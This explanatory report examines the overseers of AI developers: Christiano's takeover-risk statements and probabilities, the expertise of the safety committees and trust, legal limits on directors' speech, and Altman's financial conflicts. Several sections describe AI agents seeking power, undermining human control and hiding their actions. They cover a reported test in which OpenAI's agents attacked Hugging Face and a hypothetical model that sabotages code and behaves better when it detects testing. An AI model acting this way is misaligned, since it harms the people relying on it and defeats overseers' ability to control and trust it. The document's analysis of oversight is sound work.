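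A candidate's silence is also evidence of whether they are worried. Only 10 worried candidates refuse to sign the general statement, against 40 unworried ones, so a refusal should lower the belief that a candidate is worried to 20%. Publishing no criticism should lower it only to 39%, because 60 worried candidates and 95 unworried ones publish none. Refusing to sign the general statement is therefore stronger evidence than signing it, whereas publishing criticism that could harm the critic is stronger evidence than not publishing any.

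Real cases are less clear because nobody knows the true rates, and people also criticise companies for reasons other than worry, such as loyalty to a rival. The example also leaves out how worried a candidate is and what she would do about it.

### Paul Christiano's statement

Christiano at least partly answered both of those questions before taking part in any of the committee's decisions. He is a well-known researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and he now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In his personal statement, published on 9 September 2026, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and gave two main reasons.

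The first is that AI may soon do AI research without human help. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. AI systems that were better at research would improve the methods for training AI, which would produce systems that were better still. Diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power could stop this loop. If neither did, he thought, there might be more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He thought this would result in superintelligent systems.

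His second reason is that developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which pushes an agent to get as much reward as it can. Such an agent might come to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done, if this helped it achieve the goals it had learned. Christiano expects that if developers build superintelligence without much better methods of alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend), humans will permanently lose control of it, and most people could die.

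Christiano called the evidence on the feedback loop "very uncertain". The evidence on agents' motives is also incomplete. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a summary of his later lectures, reports his view that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, with two important differences: the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Other experts see less danger. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible short-term route to human extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

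Christiano said he was joining because the risk could fall significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and because he could bring expertise to the committee at a critical moment. He asked people not to read his decision as endorsing or criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular. A Business Standard report by Raj was headlined *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, which made his claim sound narrower than it was. He had written that the whole industry, including OpenAI, was not on track.

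He also asked the world to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He said developers could, on their own, strengthen their safety measures, slow down where necessary, share evidence about risks and about how well their precautions work, and help write common standards, but he did not set out a list of tests. Toner had asked for something similar in a 2024 talk. She wanted companies to be required to tell the public what they were building and how they managed the risks, with outside auditors so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", as OODA Loop quoted her.

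Christiano's standard is hard to apply to his own committee because outsiders can check when OpenAI released a model, but not whether the committee asked for more time and was refused.

### What Christiano's probabilities refer to

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, over three nights in Toronto in November 2026. He spoke only for himself. He said his most important sentence was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

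Press reports soon attached several probabilities to his name. They refer to different events, periods and assumptions.

| Where he gave it | Event | Period | Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| Statement, September | The same | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
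| First lecture, November | AI takeover | Three years | All things considered | "High risk", no number |
| First lecture, November | AI takeover | None given | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Something like a coin flip |
| Podcast, November | AI takeover | One year | All things considered | About 10% |
| Podcast, November | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that would slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |
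| Podcast, November | Superintelligence exists | One year | Development does not slow | About one in three |
| Wilkins, November | AI misalignment stops normal life | One year | "Overall" | Maybe 20% |

The 10% figure comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November. Asked about an AI takeover, Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This is a rough order of magnitude, and the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) conveys it fairly.

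The evidence for the 20% figure is weaker. It comes from a Futurism report, Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, which places it in the same appearance as Christiano's remarks about a coin flip and realistic policy responses. In the transcript of the first lecture, those two remarks come close together without the figure, so if the quotation is accurate, he said it at some other point. As quoted, the figure is the chance that within a year people can't go about life normally because they are dead or enslaved, "or because of collateral damage". This covers more than a takeover and might include, for example, an AI attack that shut down the power grid for months before people regained control. A person could consistently give 10% for a takeover and 20% for this wider set of disasters.

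Wilkins also wrote that the chance of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" may be a coin toss at best. The transcript doesn't support this. Christiano applied the coin toss only to the fastest and easiest path, hoped the real chance of a takeover was much lower, and didn't limit his estimate to a year.

The lecture's most quoted line was that for most people in the room, the most likely reason they will die is "because of an AI accident". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) led with it. The claim covers a whole lifetime and implies a minimum probability. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If it still caused a quarter of the deaths not caused by AI, a person would be more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer only if the probability of dying from an AI accident were above 20%.

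Christiano seems to have become more worried during the autumn. In September he put the one-year risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4%. In November he put the one-year risk of a takeover, which is nearly the same event, at about 10%. He said in the lecture that much of the three-year risk lay after the first year, which suggests his three-year figure had risen too, to above 15%. But he had warned in September that his numbers were subjective beliefs and did not come from a model that could give stable estimates, so the size of the change may not mean much.

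The longer trend is much clearer. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2023), Christiano gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Anyone who used that interview to predict his vote in 2026 would have been badly wrong. In this field, an overseer's statement can go out of date within months.

### Why serve a company you think is unsafe?

Wilkins argued that Christiano's position undermines his message. He asked why people like Christiano aren't spending every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls" if they really think their company's products could wipe out humanity. He asked readers to imagine a version of the film *Terminator 2* in which the engineer Miles Dyson learns that his work will lead to humanity's destruction but keeps going to the office.

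The comparison is imperfect because Christiano doesn't build OpenAI's models and sits on the committee that can stop their release. If he resigned, OpenAI would continue its work, and somebody less worried might take his seat. His answer in September was essentially that he could reduce the risk more from inside than from outside.

A harder version of the objection is that having Christiano, a respected critic, on OpenAI's safety committee may reassure regulators and recruits even if the committee changes nothing. Christiano limited that effect by refusing to endorse the company's practices, but he can't remove it. His answer also depends on whether OpenAI does "rise to the occasion", and he didn't say what would make him conclude that it hadn't.

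He later took a position that could help to test this, telling Patel in November that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because thieves could easily steal the results. Constantin reported him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He thought fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He was speaking as a private citizen, admitted that few people shared his view, and didn't say what anyone at either company thought.

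Security is part of his committee's job. If OpenAI continues this work, the public will know that one of the company's overseers has called it a mistake, but not whether he raised the matter in the committee, whether his colleagues disagreed, or whether they thought it was outside their powers.

### What other directors have said and paid for

Christiano's precision is unusual. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, but didn't say what that would involve. 80,000 Hours has collected predictions by Amodei and Altman that AI will soon surpass people at almost everything. These predictions are about what AI will be able to do, and someone who believes them could expect the results to be good or bad.

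Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, has argued the opposite side from Christiano just as bluntly. In a June 2023 essay he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", and in a manifesto that October he argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths and amounted to a form of murder. The public can learn far more about how he would vote on a delay from these essays than from Meta's biography of him.

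His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has also spent money to promote this outlook. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another founding donor. In 2025, he and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, an opponent of state AI laws. Brockman left OpenAI's board in November 2023, so his donations are evidence about the company's management more than its overseers.

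Large political donations are an ambiguous guide to views on AI risk. Someone who fears a catastrophe might oppose state laws because she thinks fifty sets of rules would be useless against it, while someone with no opinion about catastrophe might oppose them to protect the value of her shares. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and Brockman has a large stake in OpenAI, so self-interest alone could explain their spending. It would be stronger evidence of their beliefs if it went against their financial interests.

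### An index of what leaders say

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, considers public statements when it grades developers in its AI Safety Index. One indicator, "Extreme Risk: Transparency and Engagement", covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how openly and consistently they talk about it. By that measure, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who all signed the 2023 statement, have been far more forthcoming than the leaders of Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

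The indicator applies to a company's leadership, which in practice means its chief executive and senior scientists. Amodei and Altman are also directors, but they count because they run their companies. The index doesn't cover the opinions of each independent director or trustee, so a company could score well even if nobody who supervises its chief executive had ever said anything about AI risk.

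How openly leaders talk about the danger is also a poor guide to how well their companies have prepared for it. In July 2025 the index's expert reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, but gave no company more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. That includes the companies whose leaders spoke most freely about extinction. The December 2025 edition again gave none more than a D on that subject. The institute favours strict regulation and may be a harsh marker.

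### What limits a director's speech

Some directors may say little because the law limits what they can disclose. Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of loyalty, which includes keeping its secrets. A director who learns in a board meeting that a model has failed a safety test generally can't announce it without the board's permission. Whistleblower laws are little help to her because they mostly protect employees. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but not outside directors.

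Confidentiality did not prevent Toner from comparing two companies' published conduct, or Christiano from discussing incidents that OpenAI had already disclosed, because both relied on public information. Loyalty can still be an obstacle, since a director is supposed to act in the company's interests, and public criticism may hurt its sales or help its opponents in court. Lawsuits over such criticism are rare, and a director is much more likely to lose her seat.

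The directors of the OpenAI Foundation have more freedom to speak, because they owe their loyalty to a charity whose mission is to benefit humanity, and a warning that costs the company money may serve that mission. As an observer on the company's board, Christiano doesn't owe its shareholders a director's duties, but companies normally require board observers to sign confidentiality agreements.

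Contracts can restrict speech more than the law does. 80,000 Hours claims that Google DeepMind has had staff sign contracts that bar them for life from criticising anything Google does. A former employee who became an overseer elsewhere could still be bound by such a contract.

Listed companies must also follow Regulation FD, the SEC's rule against selective disclosure. If a director, speaking for the company, gives important unpublished information to investors or market professionals, the company must make it public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was a slip. The rule has applied to Anthropic since its listing, but it doesn't yet apply to OpenAI.

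Suppose Maria Lund, the invented director from the earlier sections, works for a listed developer. She can say publicly that she sees a one in ten chance of humans losing control of AI by 2050, because this is her own opinion and reveals nothing about the company. But if she tells a fund manager over dinner that the next model has failed a test and will be late, she has disclosed the kind of fact the rule covers. She may also have broken her duty of confidentiality and the law on insider trading.

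The difficult cases lie in between. If Lund says in an interview that she is much more worried than she was six months ago, investors may reasonably guess that she has seen something alarming in the boardroom. A cautious lawyer would tell her not to say it, even if she was worried only because of a newspaper article.

Christiano avoided this problem in September by publishing his statement as he joined the board. He had not yet attended a meeting, so nobody could read it as a leak. If he later changes his mind, he will find it harder to explain why in public, because some of his reasons may be confidential.

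## What expertise do the overseers have, and how is it described?

Overseers have to judge the evidence that managers show them, and worrying about AI risk doesn't equip them to do that. OpenAI's safety committee includes two AI safety researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Anthropic's consists of a drug company's chief executive and a former finance chief who also worked in the White House. Whether the makeup of Anthropic's committee is a weakness depends on what its members need to know and how much of that they can learn from advisers.

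### What different experts would ask

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes software without supervision. Its safety team gave the model 300 chances to sabotage the code it was working on, and the model never did. The managers report this result to the safety committee and recommend release.

A specialist in technical AI safety, the study of how to test AI systems and control their behaviour, would first ask whether the model could tell it was being tested and how hard the team tried to provoke it. She would also know that the committee could not comfortably rule out a 1% rate of sabotage from 300 clean runs, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. If customers gave the model ten million similar tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 daily acts of sabotage.

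Maria Lund, the invented director, gained experience of managing risk by running nuclear power stations. She would ask what happens if the test is wrong, who would notice the sabotage, and whether an engineer who found it at night could withdraw the model without first asking the chief executive. She would also listen for excuses, because she has seen how organisations explain away warnings.

A security specialist would think about who might steal the model or strip out its safeguards. A national security policy expert who has spent a career on alliances and arms control can judge how a foreign government might react to the release, but probably not whether the company's servers are safe.

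A lawyer or former official would ask whether the company has to report the result to a regulator, and who outside the company would suffer if the managers were wrong.

Someone who has run a large company would know how commercial pressure can lead a company to make a decision before the committee meets. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The exercise would show which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and how the delay would affect cash and pay. A former finance chief would be good at spotting a forecast designed to make any delay look ruinous.

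All these questions are worth asking, but only the safety specialist can say much about whether the 300 clean runs are evidence of safety.

### Eight appointment announcements

A developer's announcement of an overseer's appointment is usually the first, and often the only, thing the public reads about that person's qualifications. The table compares eight of these announcements, beginning with those for Anthropic's directors and trustees. Anthropic (2026) gave the most detail about work on AI policy when it introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and OpenAI (2024) gave the most about technical research when it introduced Kolter. "Not stated in the announcement" means only that the company left the subject out, so the person may still have firm views or own shares.

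| Overseer | Career | Work on AI | Severe AI risk | Financial stake in the developer | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings, Anthropic director, May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix, chief executive for over 25 years | Gave Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity | Not stated in the announcement; he mentions "safety challenges" | Not stated in the announcement | Chairman of Netflix; boards of Bloomberg and the KIPP charter schools |
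| Chris Liddell, Anthropic director, February 2026 | Finance chief of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper; deputy White House chief of staff | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Boards of Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Council on Foreign Relations; chairs an environmental foundation |
| Vas Narasimhan, Anthropic director, April 2026 | Physician; oversaw the development and approval of more than 35 medicines | Not stated in the announcement; he describes AI's uses in medicine | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Chief executive of Novartis; boards of a drug industry association, the University of Chicago and Harvard Medical School |
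| Richard Fontaine, Anthropic trustee, June 2025 | National Security Council, State Department, Congress, Defense Policy Board | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement; he mentions "profound implications" for security, jobs and human interactions | None | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic trustee, January 2026 | Justice of California's Supreme Court; served three presidential administrations | Co-led California's working group on frontier AI models; sat on a national committee on the ethics of computing research | Not stated in the announcement | None | President of the Carnegie Endowment; chair of the Hewlett Foundation |
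| Ben Bernanke, Anthropic trustee, July 2026 | Economist; chair of the Federal Reserve, 2006–2014; Nobel laureate | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement; he says the "range of outcomes" is enormous | None; paid only for time and service | Fellow of the Brookings Institution |
| Zico Kolter, OpenAI director, August 2024 | Professor and head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Research on making models robust and on automated ways to get past their safeguards | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Chief Expert at Bosch; technical adviser to the AI security startup Gray Swan |
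| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation director, September 2026 | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021; founded the Alignment Research Center | Helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback; evaluated models for the US government | Takes seriously the possibility of catastrophic risks | Not stated in the announcement | Adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

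Only Christiano's announcement mentions a view on severe AI risk. Anthropic's six appointees refer to AI's challenges or implications in general terms, if at all, so a reader can't tell from their remarks whether any of them thinks a catastrophe is likely. Anthropic itself, however, talks about such risks more than most developers do.

Anthropic tells the public that each trustee has no financial stake in the company, because the trust's independence depends on it. Its announcements of new directors don't cover this. One director, Narasimhan, does own shares. According to Financial Express, the prospectus shows that a company he owns with his wife paid nearly $10 million for Anthropic stock. He may have bought it after joining the board, in which case the announcement omitted nothing, but the public learned of the purchase only because Anthropic went public.

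Even a list of someone's positions can be hard to interpret. Anthropic listed Hastings's service on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg but gave no dates. Facebook's parent and Microsoft both develop AI, so a current seat on either board would have been a serious matter. Reuters reported in *Netflix co-founder and former CEO Reed Hastings joins Anthropic board* (2025) that he had left those two boards but was still on Bloomberg's.

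The announcements are partly publicity. In each of Anthropic's six announcements, Daniela or Dario Amodei praises the person who will help to oversee them. The praise shows why management welcomes the appointment, but is weak evidence of how well the appointee could challenge management. OpenAI's two announcements quote Bret Taylor, who chairs its boards and isn't an executive.

The column on AI work also mixes very different kinds of involvement. Hastings showed an interest in AI's effects by paying for research into how it will change work, relationships and education. Kolter's team found automated ways to break through the safeguards of language models, which is close to the work a safety committee has to check.

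### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

In its prospectus, Anthropic justified Narasimhan's board seat by citing his experience leading a large company in a highly regulated industry, Financial Express reported. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, which Sharma said helps oversee the safety and security of models.

Narasimhan's experience with drug approvals is more relevant to overseeing an AI company than it may look. A company normally has to test a new medicine in people and persuade a regulator that the results are good enough before selling it. The company has to choose its measure of success in advance, because otherwise it could search the data for something that happened to look good. Someone who has overseen dozens of approvals should notice if an AI developer's managers changed the definition of a dangerous capability after a model had met it. He should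 also know that some harms appear only after release, when many more people use the product.

The comparison has limits. An AI model, unlike a medicine, might recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends. Drug companies also submit their evidence to a regulator, which makes the final decision. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so Anthropic's committee may have to do some of the regulator's work, while Narasimhan has spent most of his career on the side of companies applying for approval.

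Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want him. It has launched a product for scientists and bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio for $400 million in stock, and Financial Express argued that his knowledge of clinical trials and approvals is useful for that business. Anthropic's announcement cited both his record in a regulated industry and AI's promise in medicine, but readers can't tell which mattered more to the trustees who chose him.

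Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) noted that Liddell had played a key role in taking General Motors public. Anthropic appointed him nine months before its own listing, so that experience was probably one reason it chose him. His time in government could still help the committee judge how officials would respond to a dangerous model, and as a former finance chief he is the right person to test claims about what a delay would cost.

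Neither man's announcement contains any evidence that he could assess a technical safety test himself. Both also have limited time. Narasimhan runs Novartis and chairs the board's compensation committee.

The trust's other choices fit the same pattern. All four directors it has put on the board had been the chief executive or finance chief of a large company. When Anthropic introduced Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, it stressed his experience building technology companies and how useful his knowledge of data infrastructure would be to its business customers. The director with the strongest background in AI safety research is probably Dario Amodei, who worked in the field before he co-founded Anthropic, but he is the chief executive, whose decisions the other directors are supposed to check.

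OpenAI's committee has the opposite strengths. Kolter and Christiano can examine a test in detail, but neither has run a large company or a hazardous plant. Other members can fill those gaps. When Kolter joined in 2024, the committee also included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. A committee of researchers can add business experience more easily than a committee of executives can add a researcher, because far more candidates have business experience.

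### Does the trust need AI safety experts?

The same criticism applies to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose most of Anthropic's directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded after reading the prospectus that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the trustees' expertise should matter more over time.

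Anthropic's own descriptions support him. When Anthropic introduced Bernanke in July 2026, it described the trustees' collective experience as spanning "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics". Three months later, although no AI safety researcher had joined the trustees in the meantime, Anthropic's prospectus listed AI safety first among the fields in which it intends them to have expertise.

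The trust's membership did change in that time. Cuéllar had done more work on AI policy than the other trustees, but he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, joined in October. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He uses AI tools daily and has written about how to keep research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question.

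A background in physics may be the closest thing the trust has to expertise in AI safety. A physicist who has spent decades separating faint signals from instrument errors would see at once that 300 clean test runs prove little. He would be less likely to know how a model might have detected that it was being tested.

Christiano, a specialist, served on the trust until 2024, when he left to work on AI safety for the government. So Anthropic can't easily argue that specialists are unsuitable for the role.

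The company could argue that its trustees don't need research expertise. Their main job is to pick directors, which may depend more on judging people well than on judging experiments. They also advise on AI's effects on society, where knowledge of economics, diplomacy and public health is useful. Liddell made the general point when he joined the board, saying that "the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves". An organisation can have excellent researchers and still ignore them, and people who have worked in government or regulated industries know more than most researchers about preventing that. The trustees or directors can hire technical advisers when they need them.

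This is a good argument against filling the trust with researchers, but a weaker one for having none. Trustees who can't assess technical ability will struggle to choose a director for it, and so far they have chosen executives. An adviser can help, but she has no vote and answers only the questions the trustees think to ask. If management selects her, her advice is also a weak check on management.

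The trustees also have to judge some risk assessments themselves. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether an assessment is adequate. But Sharma pointed out that if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly on the grounds that its systems add relatively little to the danger other developers' systems already pose, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report containing that argument.

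This is one of the hardest arguments in the field to check. For example, Anthropic might want to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and its managers might say that a rival's model is nearly as capable. The trustees would need to know whether the two companies tested their models in comparable ways, whether only Anthropic's model can complete an important step, and whether the rival might withdraw its model if Anthropic held back. Fontaine and Bernanke could be very helpful with the last question. They would probably need a specialist for the others, and they would have to decide how far to trust her when the company stood to gain billions.

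Some critics want full-time trustees with expertise in AI safety. Full-time trustees would at least have enough time for the work. Fontaine and Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, each run another organisation, and reading a long risk report properly could take a week. But working full-time could make trustees less independent. Anthropic pays trustees a fee now, but those who have other jobs can afford to lose it. A full-time trustee might live on it. Trustees serve one-year terms, and their colleagues choose trustees in consultation with the company, so she might hesitate to refuse a release if she thought they would then not renew her term. Longer terms would reduce that risk.

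Expertise can also bring conflicts of interest, because many AI safety researchers gained theirs at a developer and may still own its shares or have close friends there. The trust could avoid this by choosing an academic, or someone willing to sell their shares. It has an empty seat, and filling it with a specialist would answer most of the objection without turning the five-member trust into a panel of researchers.

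### Skills matrices and counts of AI expertise

Many listed companies summarise their directors' expertise in a skills matrix, a table with a row for each director, a column for each skill, and a tick where the board thinks a director has that skill. It usually appears in the proxy statement. American law doesn't require a matrix. In 2017 New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's public pension funds, asked 151 companies to publish one. Australia's corporate governance code recommends that listed companies disclose a matrix or explain why they haven't, but the matrix can describe the board as a whole without showing which director has which skill.

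A skills matrix makes it easy to see which skills a board lacks if its columns are narrow enough. Of the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust, Kreps and Hastings would each get a tick in a column headed "technology", and Liddell could claim one for having run Microsoft's finances, so the board would look well qualified. But the announcements of their appointments give no grounds for giving any of the four a tick in a column headed "research on AI safety".

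Boards choose the headings and often rely on directors to rate themselves, so the ratings can be generous. Lund, for instance, might honestly tick "AI" because her power stations used machine learning to predict when pumps would fail. Investors would learn almost nothing from this about whether she could question a test of a model's intentions.

Counts of boards with AI expertise have the same defect. The accounting firm EY found in 2025 that 44% of the Fortune 100 companies it examined mentioned AI when describing a director's qualifications, up from 26% the year before. Boards replace only a few directors each year, so much of this increase probably came from companies rewriting the biographies of existing directors. Some of those directors may have learned a lot about AI in the meantime, but a count of mentions would not distinguish a director who had designed models from one who had approved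 a bank's chatbot or taken a short course.

A loose definition may do little harm at a bank or a retailer, where directors mostly need to know whether the company is buying sensible products, using them lawfully and protecting its customers' data. At a company that builds the most capable models, a director may have to decide whether a test result is believable, and very few of the people behind that 44% are likely to have done that kind of work. A tick for "AI" could cover both Kolter, who has spent years finding ways to break models' safeguards, and Hastings, who gave a college money to study AI's effects.

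## Which financial and personal conflicts are disclosed?

The public knows more about Sam Altman's conflicts of interest than about those of anyone else who oversees an AI company. Most of this information came from a lawsuit and a newspaper investigation, and little came from OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, which removes the most obvious conflict but leaves others, such as those arising from who funds the organisations they run.

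### What OpenAI's board did not know in 2023

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of its directors, used to run the startup investor Y Combinator and has invested in hundreds of young companies, some of which later did business with OpenAI. In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Mint as *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, that some of the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 thought he had disclosed too little about these investments and felt they could not tell how he might personally benefit from the deals he pursued for OpenAI.

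Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave an example on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI had launched in 2021 to invest in AI startups with money from Microsoft and other outside investors. Axios had reported his legal ownership three months earlier. OpenAI replied that the arrangement was temporary and meant to get the fund started quickly, and that Altman had no financial interest in it. By April 2024, OpenAI had transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

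If OpenAI's account is right, Altman made no money from the fund. But whoever controls a venture fund can choose which companies it backs, and its investments can raise the value of shares they already own. The directors could not have checked for this without knowing that he controlled the fund.

Altman had also told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. In late 2024 he acknowledged that he had held small indirect stakes through funds run by Sequoia and Y Combinator, and that he still held the Y Combinator stake. Careful accounts now describe him as having no "direct" equity. OpenAI paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024.

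Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, so he has less reason to rush out a model to lift its share price. But he can still gain from OpenAI's growth because his fortune is invested in other companies, including some that sell it power, chips and software and benefit when it grows. He has also pledged startup shares as security for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which he uses to invest in more companies. This gives him another reason to want the pledged shares to keep their value.

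After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board created an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and executives, and in March 2024 it announced a stronger conflict of interest policy. According to Mint, the board never disclosed the policy's details, so outsiders can't tell whether Altman needs permission to invest in one of OpenAI's suppliers, or what happens if he invests without it.

### The Helion proposal

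Altman's largest known holding is in Helion, a company trying to build the first commercial nuclear fusion plant. He testified that he first invested in 2015. He put in another $375 million in 2021 and sat on its board until March 2026. Helion has no revenue. It missed its 2024 target of producing more electricity than it used, although it said its machine had reached other technical milestones.

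The Journal reported that Altman asked OpenAI to put roughly $500 million into Helion's next funding round, at a valuation of about $35 billion. Investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion in January 2025. Employees who examined the request doubted the technology, and some avoided the Slack channel for discussing it because they feared their messages could end up in court. OpenAI refused to invest but agreed to a deal that gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035.

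Altman said he had stayed out of OpenAI's decisions about Helion. When he left Helion's board, he wrote that he would "still be recused from negotiations" because he kept his financial interest, as Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reported. OpenAI's refusal is evidence that its staff or directors could turn down a deal he wanted. The electricity deal is harder to judge, because Helion used it to attract other investors. In June, Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026) reported that Helion's valuation had nearly tripled since the previous year. The contract presumably helped, but outsiders can't tell how much.

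Altman also proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of the rocket company Stoke Space, in which his husband had invested through what is now the couple's family office. The Journal also reported that he asked SoftBank, which was then negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, to back Helion. SoftBank agreed. In January 2026 OpenAI said it was investing in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped to start. He sits on its board but owns no shares, according to his spokesperson.

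On 12 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. This court exhibit was the first official list of these holdings to become public. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* reported their values at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, $258 million in the drug company Retro Biosciences and $3.2 million in the chipmaker Cerebras.

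### The letters from Congress and the states

On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman as part of an investigation into whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they hold shares in. Its chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing on how OpenAI identifies conflicts, for every conflict policy since 2015, and for documents on the audit committee. He set a deadline of 22 May.

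Four days later ten Republican attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. (The Journal's report, carried in Hindustan Times as *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, named only six.) They alleged that Altman had "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They worried that their states' pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares through index funds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

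Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* set out what they wanted OpenAI to disclose:

- all Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future;
- every deal in which he sought OpenAI's help for a company he had invested in, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it;
- the circumstances of his removal in 2023, including what the board found about his candour, and what OpenAI has done since to fix the problems;
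- how OpenAI will manage and disclose his conflicts once it is listed.

The letters are weak evidence that Altman did anything wrong, because both relied on the Journal's reporting and didn't independently confirm it. Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. But political motives don't make the requests unreasonable, since a pension fund would want the same information.

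OpenAI had no duty to answer either letter in public. Comer sent a request, not a subpoena, and the attorneys general wrote to the SEC, which declined to comment. OpenAI's leaders answered similar accusations under oath that week. Bret Taylor, who chairs its boards, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. Taylor joined after Altman's firing, so his testimony doesn't establish what the earlier directors knew, and saying anything else would have meant criticising his own board's supervision. Altman testified that he had followed standard recusal procedures. The jury then rejected Musk's suit because he had brought it too late, without deciding the question of self-dealing.

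Aguilar and Bracy added in July that their coalition had also written to the SEC, and that California's Attorney General had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They did not say whether the investigation concerned Altman's investments.

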